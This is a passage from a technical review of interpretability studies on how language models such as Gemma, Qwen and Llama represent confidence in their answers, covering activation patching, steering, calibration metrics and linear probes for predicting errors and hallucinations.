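| Line break to the answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |

Information from the answer seems to move first to the line-break token and then, a few layers later, to the final colon token. The model doesn't seem to assess the question and answer directly at the colon, so these results count against the strict just-in-time hypothesis.

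The model could still assess its answer after it starts to read the request, at any of the hundred-plus tokens of instructions between the line break and the final colon in the original prompt. With this prompt, blocking all later tokens from attending to the line break changed only 20% of ratings. Blocking attention to the answer from all tokens after it changed 70%, but this fell to 40% when the line break alone could still attend to the answer. So the line break carries a good part of the information, but other tokens probably also get it directly from the answer. Kumaran and colleagues regard stored confidence as the main route, but not the only one.

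### Does "richer" mean more accurate?

Kumaran and colleagues then asked what the stored signal contains. If stated confidence were a readout of token probabilities, those probabilities should predict it well. But their six log-probability measures together explained only 10.0% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the hidden state at the line break, at layer 40, explained a further 38.0%. (In another analysis, with a differently tuned probe, it explained about 75%, so the exact share depends on how one fits the probe.)

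They conclude that stated confidence reflects a "richer" evaluation of the answer than token probabilities do. Stated confidence does contain information that token probabilities lack, but this doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. If Gemma rated every geography answer ten points too high and every music answer ten points too low, the hidden state would probably predict these shifts and token probabilities wouldn't, but the shifts would make the ratings less accurate.

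The accuracy figures don't support a stronger reading, because Gemma's stated confidence had a slightly lower AUROC than the mean log-probability (0.71 against 0.75). Each could still contain information that the other lacks. To find out, one would have to check whether the two together predict correctness better than the log-probability alone.

Confidence ratings also vary with the prompt, even when the answer is the same. When Gemma rated the same answers under two prompts, one with the instructions before the answer and one with them after it, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63.

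### How far the result extends

The line break also mattered when Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma for a number from 0 to 100, and when they used maths problems or multiple-choice questions instead of trivia. On the multiple-choice questions, however, transplants had a clear effect only from high-confidence to low-confidence trials. Most of Gemma's ratings on those questions were high, which may have made an effect in the other direction harder to detect.

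Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another company, showed the same order of positions and layers, though steering had a weaker effect. Its stated confidence was well calibrated (ECE of 0.06) but only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.65).

In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering, patching and transplanting at the line break affected the confidence ratings, but ablating the line break did not. Probes predicted the rating increasingly well along the written reasoning, and best at its last token. The final colon could therefore get much the same information from the reasoning when the line break was ablated. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", which left few low ratings to study.

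### Components that push the rating up

Later layers could distort a sensible stored estimate and make the stated confidence too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They looked for components inside the models that inflate this rating.

Zhao and colleagues needed a measure that changes smoothly when a component changes, which a written number doesn't. They took the average logit for a set of high ratings and subtracted the average for a set of low ones:

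$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of the number $c$, $H$ contains 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and $L$ contains 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. If the high ratings have an average logit of 14 and the low ones an average of 4, then $D$ is 10. The correlation between changes in $D$ and changes in the written rating was 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

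Zhao and colleagues then replaced wrong answers with the true ones before asking for the rating. For example, when a model was asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, it answered "architect", and the researchers changed this to "politician". In some cases $D$ fell sharply even though the new answer was correct. The researchers used only these cases to search for the source of overconfidence.

For each connection between components, they multiplied the change in what it carried by the sensitivity of $D$ to that change, averaged over five steps between the two versions of the prompt. This approximates patching every connection separately but takes much less computation. In Qwen, the highest-scoring components were mostly MLPs in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, which has 28 layers, two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several MLPs from layer 14 onwards had the clearest effects. Some early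 MLPs in Llama also scored highly, but ablating them one at a time had no effect.

Most of the components recurred across three sets of questions, so they aren't specific to one topic or format. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced $D$ by 74% to 79%.

But in a control experiment on Qwen, inserting a false answer lowered $D$ about as much as inserting the true one. The average drop was 8.50 for the true answer, 7.71 for a plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", and 8.68 for an unrelated one, such as "board game". Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model gave, largely regardless of whether it is true. Their selection of cases may contribute to this result, because questions on which inserting the true answer lowers confidence may be ones on which any replacement would.

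The same search on cases where the truth raised confidence found an entirely different set of ten highest-scoring components. The original components therefore explain one kind of overconfident error, not stated confidence in general.

### Better calibration can mean less information

Zhao and colleagues next altered the ten highest-scoring components while the models rated their answers. They either replaced each component's output with its average over the prompts with true answers, or subtracted from its output $\alpha$ times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. The results below are for PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects.

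| Model and intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, steering at α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, steering at α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, steering at α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, replacement with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

An ECE of 0.018 is almost perfect, but a model would have an ECE of zero if it gave every answer the same confidence rating, equal to its overall accuracy. For a model that is right 20% of the time, that constant rating would have a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

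The Llama result looks very much like this. A constant rating would produce a Brier score of 0.161 if Llama's accuracy on PopQA was about 20%. That is plausible, because Qwen's mean rating of 66% and its ECE of 0.492 imply an accuracy of about 17%. Steering Llama more strongly, at α = 0.7 or 0.8, also left the Brier score at 0.163, as expected if the ratings had already collapsed to a single value. At α = 0.5 the ECE was worse but the Brier score was better, so the ratings must have separated right from wrong answers better. Choosing the intervention with the lowest ECE would therefore give less useful ratings.

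The improvement in Qwen is more convincing. With an accuracy of 17%, a constant rating would score about 0.141 at best, and the steered model scored 0.130, so its ratings still contained a little information about individual answers. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would have shown this directly.

The interventions are also less dependable than the PopQA results suggest. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing outputs with averages lowered the ECE from 0.647 to 0.155 on PopQA, but only from 0.626 to 0.615 on questions from Google searches. Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction of the ratings, reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008 without changing the network. Zhao and colleagues say they aimed to find the mechanism, not to outperform such corrections. The interventions still show that a few late components strongly affect the rating, even where they make it less informative.

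### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model that has an internal estimate of its confidence could also use it to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The models first had to choose one of four answers. The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer, and told the models to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.

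In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, confidence in the first round predicted which questions the model would decline in the second. This confidence was the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. It had about ten times as large an effect on declining as the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

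GPT-4o didn't use its confidence very well when deciding which questions to decline. It declined 56.6% of them, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.90, so declining the 56.6% it was least confident about should have raised accuracy much further. Confidence influences the decision, but much of the decision depends on something else.

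To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with low-confidence steering and 53.7% with high-confidence steering.

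The change is large, but it is less informative because of how they built the direction. They contrasted trials in which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to declining with trials in which the preference was weak. Adding this direction should make Gemma decline less often whether or not the direction represents confidence that the answer is right. A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to probability moving from the "decline" option to the answers. But Gemma always chose the likeliest option, so it declined exactly when "decline" had the highest probability. The analysis therefore mostly restates the decision in terms of probabilities and can't show that confidence caused it.

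In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, stated confidence helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for the probability of the chosen answer. But it was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. We would expect this pattern if stated confidence and the decision to decline both draw on an internal state that affects behaviour but isn't especially accurate.

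Gemma's hidden state just before the answer is consistent with this account. It explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the rescaled probabilities. A difference in prompts could explain the apparent conflict with the trivia experiments, where the position before the answer had no effect on the rating. In the multiple-choice task, the model has already processed every possible answer by that point, so it can already evaluate them.

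Models can also take an explicit confidence threshold into account when deciding whether to answer. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only above a given confidence, higher thresholds made it decline more often. But when its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%, although the instruction, taken literally, called for an answer. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

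### Catching and correcting errors

To decline a question, a model has to judge its answer in advance, but it can also review an answer it has already given and decide that it is wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers, asked whether each was correct, and then let it answer again.

Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. The second attempt raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

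Kumaran and colleagues use a distinction from research on human decisions. In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same signal that chose the answer. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the choice. They argue that a first-order system can't detect its errors, because the answer it chose always has the highest confidence. That claim seems too strong, since the highest confidence can still be low. If "form" has a probability of 30% and every alternative has less than 10%, a system that has only these numbers could conclude that "form" is probably wrong.

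Their data are better evidence for a separate evaluation. Among Gemma's wrong answers, token log-probabilities couldn't predict which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence could (0.74). The hidden state at the line break after the answer was the best predictor (0.96), even though the request to check the answer comes later in the prompt.

This number measures how well the hidden state predicts Gemma's verdict, and the verdict is often wrong. A signal that predicted the verdict perfectly would still miss the 68% of errors that Gemma marks as correct. So the result doesn't support the claim that the hidden state contains much more information about accuracy than the stated confidence does.

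The hidden state predicts to some extent which corrections will succeed. When Gemma revised a wrong answer, the revision was right about a third of the time. Stated confidence and the other output measures couldn't predict which revisions were right. A probe at the line break could, but only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61 over 856 revisions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.77, against 0.57 for the output measures. This is the study's best evidence that the hidden state contains useful information that the model doesn't express.

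The researchers also repeated the patching experiment. After they replaced the answer's tokens with averages, Gemma could barely distinguish right from wrong answers. Restoring the layer-30 hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of this ability. But ablating the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries similar information.

### The gap between stated and internal confidence

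If hidden states contain information about accuracy, a model's stated confidence might be unreliable because the model doesn't use that information when it writes the rating. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, based on experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

Miao and Ungar sampled 50 answers to each question and measured accuracy as the share that were right. They then trained one linear probe to predict this share and another to predict the confidence the model stated. In the base version of Qwen, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and the confidence probe explained up to 85%. But the probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately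 from the confidence it will state.

However, perpendicular weights don't guarantee separate signals. Suppose two entries of the hidden state always rise and fall together, and one probe reads only the first entry while the other reads only the second. Their weight vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, yet their outputs always match. The two probes in this study also used different prompts, which could explain some of the difference. With one prompt, the model only had to answer. With the other, it had to rate its chances without answering.

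Another measurement by Miao and Ungar points to a weak link between accuracy and confidence. They computed a direction for each by taking differences between average hidden states. When all the hidden states came from the prompt that asked only for confidence, the two directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When a prompt asked for both the answer and the confidence, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem disrupts the model's confidence. But they report taking all hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal therefore shows an effect of asking for both at once, and the reasoning itself may not be responsible.

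Miao and Ungar showed by steering that the confidence direction affects the confidence a model states. In Llama, steering moved average confidence on trivia questions from 18% to 88%. A direction found on maths problems also worked on other kinds of questions, though the effect was much smaller in Qwen. They then used a probe's estimate of accuracy to decide how far to steer each rating, and report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The probe has to be trained on questions with known answers, so this result shows that someone can extract the information from outside, but not that the model could report it unaided.

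Zhao and colleagues found a similar separation in Qwen2.5-3B. Only about three of the ten components most important for the rating were also among the ten most important for retrieving the answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can change a reasoning model's internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisive it sounds.

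### Is this introspection?

A model introspects, in a minimal sense, if its report about its own state depends on that state. Gemma 3 27B partly meets this definition, because researchers can change its confidence rating by changing a hidden state that formed before they requested the rating. The rating therefore isn't just a phrase that Gemma has learned to attach to every answer.

A stronger sense requires the model to have information about itself that an outside observer with the same general knowledge would lack. The evidence for this is weak. Gemma rated an answer it read in its prompt, and it could have judged whether "form" fits the question in the same way if someone else had written it. In the error-detection study, it was better at spotting wrong answers it hadn't written. On a scale where zero means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, it scored 1.67 on its own answers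 and between 2.57 and 5.08 on answers from elsewhere. Many of those were easier to reject, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is particularly bad at spotting its own errors. But it does show that the model can spot errors without any record of having produced the answer.

The state from which Gemma began its trivia answers also had no effect on its ratings, though a model that monitored how it arrived at an answer might be expected to use that state. In the abstention study, the hidden state before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 for the rescaled probabilities. Once Kumaran and colleagues accounted for those probabilities and for stated confidence, no remaining information about correctness helped predict when Gemma would decline. They describe this as a lack of privileged access to whether the answer is right.

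Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the stored estimate amounts to introspection in a stronger sense. Researchers could test this by having two models with similar knowledge but different errors rate their own answers and each other's. If each model predicted its own errors better than the other model did, even when the answers were equally plausible, it would have to be using information about itself.

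## Probes that predict whether an answer will be right

Besides using a model's stated confidence, researchers can train a probe on a hidden state to predict whether the model's answer is correct, as Miao and Ungar did in three open models. Such probes work fairly well on factual questions and need only one pass through the network. It is less clear what they detect. They might be detecting something the model represents about its own errors, or how difficult the question is, or how famous its subject is.

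### How to train a probe

A logistic probe is a linear probe that adds a constant $b$ to its weighted sum of the hidden state $h$ and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance that the answer is right. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%.

Researchers label each of the model's answers $y = 1$ if it is right and $y = 0$ if it is wrong, and save the hidden state at one layer and one token position. They set some questions aside for testing and fit the weights to the rest by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

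$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

This loss is larger for confident mistakes. If an answer is wrong, predicting a 60% chance that it is right adds 0.9 to the sum, while predicting a 99% chance adds 4.6.

Fitting often starts with all weights at zero and changes them in steps of size $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i$$

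Each training step moves the weights towards the hidden states of right answers and away from those of wrong answers, and answers with worse current predictions have more effect. Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with right answers at (4, 0) and (6, 2) and wrong answers at (0, 3) and (2, 5). With zero weights, every prediction is 50%. One step with $\eta = 1$ gives $w = (1, -0.75)$ and leaves $b$ at zero.

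| Hidden state | Answer | $w \cdot h + b$ | Predicted chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | right | 4.00 | 98% |
| (6, 2) | right | 4.50 | 99% |
| (0, 3) | wrong | −2.25 | 10% |
| (2, 5) | wrong | −1.75 | 15% |
| (3, 2) | new | 1.50 | 82% |

After this step, $w$ points from the average hidden state of the wrong answers, (1, 4), to that of the right answers, (5, 1). The first step always gives this direction if the two groups are equally large. Some researchers skip the remaining steps and use the difference between the two averages as their probe.

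Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so a probe can easily fit noise. With 4,096 weights, it can almost always separate 400 training answers perfectly, even if their labels are random. Only the score on new questions is informative, and even that score can be inflated if researchers test a probe at all 32 layers and report the best result, because part of its lead will be luck. They should choose the layer using a separate set of questions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on altered versions of true and false statements, using whichever of six layers worked best on the original statements.

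### Reading the subject, the question or the answer

A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so its position limits what a probe can predict. If a prompt begins with Napoleon's name, the hidden state at the name can reflect what the model associates with Napoleon, but not which fact the prompt will ask for. A probe on that hidden state can at best predict how well the model does on average on questions about Napoleon.

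A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of a question can predict whether the model will answer that question correctly, but it can't distinguish between different answers to the same question. If the model samples ten answers and six are right, all ten follow the same hidden state, so the best possible prediction is a 60% chance that each is right.

A probe that reads the hidden state after the answer can score the answers "Honolulu" and "Chicago" differently, because that state also depends on what the model wrote. But it may be detecting that a statement is false, regardless of who wrote it. In that case, its success shows that the model can recognise an error, not that it can anticipate one.

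Probing several positions helps tell these cases apart. In their study of error correction in Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues probed the last token of the answer, the line break after it and the end of the prompt, and used the third token of the question as a control. A probe that worked equally well at the third token would probably be relying on the type of question, because the model has hardly begun to process the question by then.

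### From trained self-assessment to simple probes

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they could answer a question. The researchers added an output for P(IK), the probability that "I know", and read it at the last token of the question. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and trained the model to predict the share that was right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 and were very well calibrated.

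P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The largest model's estimated probability of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had used only questions without added context.

The share of right answers isn't a perfect measure of knowledge, though. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picks one at random will seem to know the answer about 75% of the time.

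Kadavath and colleagues also ran a version of the cross-model test that could reveal stronger introspection. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on different text, and gave each its own P(IK) output. They looked at trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on questions that only B got right and 41% on questions that only A got right.

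The predictions therefore contain only a little information about the particular model. A second experiment gave a similar result. When the researchers trained P(IK) on B's record of right and wrong answers, the AUROC was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. With A's record, it was 0.863 from either starting point. Most of what P(IK) captures seems to be common to both models, such as how difficult a question is.

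Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) by fine-tuning the whole model along with the new output, so it isn't a probe in the strict sense. A probe leaves the model unchanged and can only find a signal that was already there, whereas fine-tuning could have created one that the original model lacked.

According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed complete statements, some true and some false, to two open models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, on the hidden states to distinguish true statements from false ones. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about one topic. But the researchers wrote the statements, so the results don't show whether a model can predict its own errors. *Truth is Universal* (2024) also points out that Azaria and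 Mitchell trained only on affirmative statements. Classifiers trained this way fail on negated statements, so they can't have learned a general signal for truth.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, probed an earlier position, the subject's name, to predict the share of questions about the subject that a model would answer correctly. They gave several models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters the words "This document describes" followed by a name. They then read the hidden state at the name's last token, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way through the network, and applied the logistic formula without a constant. Their data covered 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each.

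On new subjects, the predictions correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, while the subject's Wikipedia page views correlated with it at only 0.25 to 0.32. The page-view figures understate the importance of fame, because a few pages get vastly more views than the rest and an ordinary correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. When Gottesman and Geva put page views on a logarithmic scale, their correlation with how much of a biography by the chat model Vicuna 13B would be true rose from 0.37 to 0.65, compared with 0.66 for the probe. The probe stayed ahead in the other settings.

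Gottesman and Geva next fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Accuracy on the trained subject rose by 16 percentage points on average, and the probe's prediction rose by 18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but the probe's predictions for them hardly changed. For 85 of these other subjects, they took the name's hidden states from a middle layer and patched them in just before the end of the network, skipping the layers between. This brought accuracy almost back to its original level. The facts were still in the hidden states, but the later layers had stopped passing them on. The probe seems to track what the model has stored about a subject more closely than what it will answer.

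The method scores a model's knowledge of a subject as a whole rather than of individual facts. For example, it might predict that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but it would not predict whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, placed their probe at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Instead of fitting a logistic probe, they used the difference between the average hidden states before right and wrong answers:

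$$w = \mu_{right} - \mu_{wrong}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. In the two-entry example, $w$ is (4, −3) and the midpoint is (3, 2.5), so the new answer at (3, 2) scores 0.3. It lies slightly on the side of the right answers. The score is a distance, not a probability, so the study reports AUROC and not calibration.

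For each model, the researchers chose a layer using 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia set, and fitted the direction on other questions from the same set. Predictions were poor in the early layers and improved until around the middle of the network, where they levelled off. The researchers then tested the direction on new trivia questions and, without refitting it, on five other sets. Four of these covered which country a city is in, when notable people were born, which country won an Olympic event, and simple sums. The fifth was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

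They compared the direction with two other methods. One was to ask the model how likely it was to answer correctly. The other was a text classifier that had no access to the model's hidden states and worked from an embedding of the question, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate OpenAI model produces to represent the text. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models, with the direction and the text classifier both trained on trivia.

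| Questions | Hidden-state direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.50 to 0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

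On trivia, the text classifier in the table beat the hidden-state direction in five of the six models. A more flexible text classifier, based on decision trees, beat the direction in all six, by 3 to 11 points. Much of a model's success on trivia can therefore be predicted from the question alone. The comparison slightly favors the text classifiers, because the hidden-state direction is a difference of averages, which is about the simplest probe there is. A better probe might extract more from the same hidden states.

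Outside trivia, the direction usually did better than both alternatives. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception on arithmetic, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 and the direction had 0.835. The results show that hidden states contain something that generalizes better than text embeddings do. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that it is a signal of the model's own competence, which the text of the question lacks, but it could also be a good general measure of difficulty or fame. To rule that out, they would have to check, as Kadavath and colleagues did, whether one model's hidden states predict its own errors better than they predict another model's errors.

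The most extreme scores for Mistral 7B fit the simpler explanation. Its highest-scoring right answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers put the birth of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, ten years too late. That high score matches Milne's fame but not the accuracy of the answer.

Some models replied that they didn't know, even though the prompt called for an answer in a fixed format. The scores before these replies were lower than those before other wrong answers, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also represents confidence. They had counted these replies as wrong when they fitted the direction. That alone would lower the scores, but it doesn't explain as easily why they were lower than the scores for other wrong answers.

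The direction worked well when it was computed from only 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it did as well as with all 48,540. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues see this as evidence that the model represents correctness along a single direction. The evidence is fairly weak, because the direction is computed from averages, and averages stabilize with little data whatever they represent.

On the word problems, the trivia direction's predictions were close to guessing in most models, and adding more trivia questions didn't help. A direction fitted to the word problems classified 65% to 67% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. So the hidden states contain some information about success in mathematical reasoning, but it lies along a different direction. The models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, so the result may not hold for models that solve most of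 them.

### A near-perfect score on an easy test

Some studies report probes with scores much closer to 1 than these. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Quantized models store their weights with fewer bits, here four, so that they fit on a cheap graphics card. The best linear probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on four sets of 400 items each. Methods that sample several answers scored no higher than 0.541.

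Aiersilan used datasets that supplied both right and wrong answers, and read the model's hidden state at the end of each supplied answer. The probes therefore had to recognise false answers that the model hadn't written, while the sampling methods measured how much the model's own answers to the prompt varied. If a model is sure that the capital of France is Paris, its samples will agree with each other whether the supplied answer is "Paris" or "Berlin". Aiersilan acknowledges that this mismatch explains the low scores for sampling, so the study doesn't show that probes are better than sampling at finding a model's own errors.

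The highest scores came from an artificial set of statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, where the linear probes reached 0.998 in Mistral and 1.000 in the other two models. Aiersilan built this set from 78 facts, using one true and one false answer for each, yet it has 200 true and 200 false items. Unless the wording varied, each true statement must appear two or three times on average. A random split would then put copies of the same statement in both the training and test sets, so a probe could get a perfect score by memorising which statements are true, without finding any general signal of truth.

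Even without copies, these statements are a very easy test. All three models probably know the capital of France, and the false answers are plainly false. A probe that perfectly separates the true statements from the false ones may not help with an obscure question that the model gets wrong.

The probes did almost as well on HaluEval, at 0.997 to 0.998, though its questions are more varied. Another language model wrote the false answers in this set, so they may differ from true ones in style or length. This is more likely given that a simple measure of how widely the last token's attention spreads in the first layer separated true from false answers in Llama with an AUROC of 0.941. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. But first-layer attention depends only on the tokens and their positions, so it can reflect matching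 words or answer length, and hardly whether a claim is true. A classifier given only the answer's text would show how much such cues contribute.

On TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers reflect common misconceptions, the linear probes reached 0.904 to 0.915. These scores are still high, but they are somewhat optimistic because Aiersilan picked the best layer for each model and dataset.

### Errors that resemble recall

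The main challenge to probes comes from Cheang and colleagues, who argue that hidden states reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They use the term "associated hallucinations" for errors that rest on a learned link to the subject, such as saying Obama was born in Chicago, and "unassociated hallucinations" for guesses made without such a link.

They sorted the errors by how far the output probabilities moved, from $P$ to $Q$, when they blocked attention from the subject's tokens. Their measure of this change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

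$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. If two possible answers go from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, it is 0.19, using natural logarithms. The cut-off is the average divergence for right answers, and it classified about one in six of LLaMA-3-8B's errors as associated. The Obama example is an illustration, and the actual prompts asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth.

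Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate right answers from one type of error at a time, using 1,000 of each for training and 200 of each for testing. They gave each probe the hidden state at the subject's name, the attention from the last token to the name, or the hidden state at the last token. For comparison, they also tried the answer's probability and the subject's Wikipedia page views. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random splits.

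| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

In LLaMA, every method detected unassociated errors well, scoring 0.86 to 0.93, and associated errors poorly, scoring 0.48 to 0.69. The scores near 0.5 come from answer probability and page views. The probes did somewhat better on associated errors, at 0.58 to 0.69, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors, but not enough to detect them reliably. At one cut-off, the last-token probe flagged 87% of unassociated errors, but also 7.5% of right answers. For associated errors, the same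 cut-off flagged 60% of the errors and 32% of right answers.

An overall score can hide this weakness. If a single probe matched the best LLaMA scores on both types of error, its AUROC over all errors would still be 0.89, because unassociated errors are five times as common. The probe would be much less reliable than that for a user who asked mostly about famous people, because associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy, it may have made an associated error.

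Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to refuse. They fine-tuned LLaMA to keep 1,000 of its right answers and to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to one type of error. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type. But it refused only 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had originally answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it still refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

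### How much of the result follows from the labels?

Part of this result follows from how the researchers labeled the errors. They counted an error as associated only if the output depended on the subject more than it does for the average right answer. Associated errors therefore resemble right answers in this respect, and unassociated errors differ from most right answers. Any detector that relies on how much the subject influences the output will catch unassociated errors and miss associated ones.

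Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their finding that blocking attention has similar effects on right answers and associated errors. As independent evidence, they cite experiments that altered the hidden states at the subject's name or at the last token. Both changes strongly affected right answers and associated errors, and affected unassociated errors less. They also compared last-token hidden states within each group. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the average cosine similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for right answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors.

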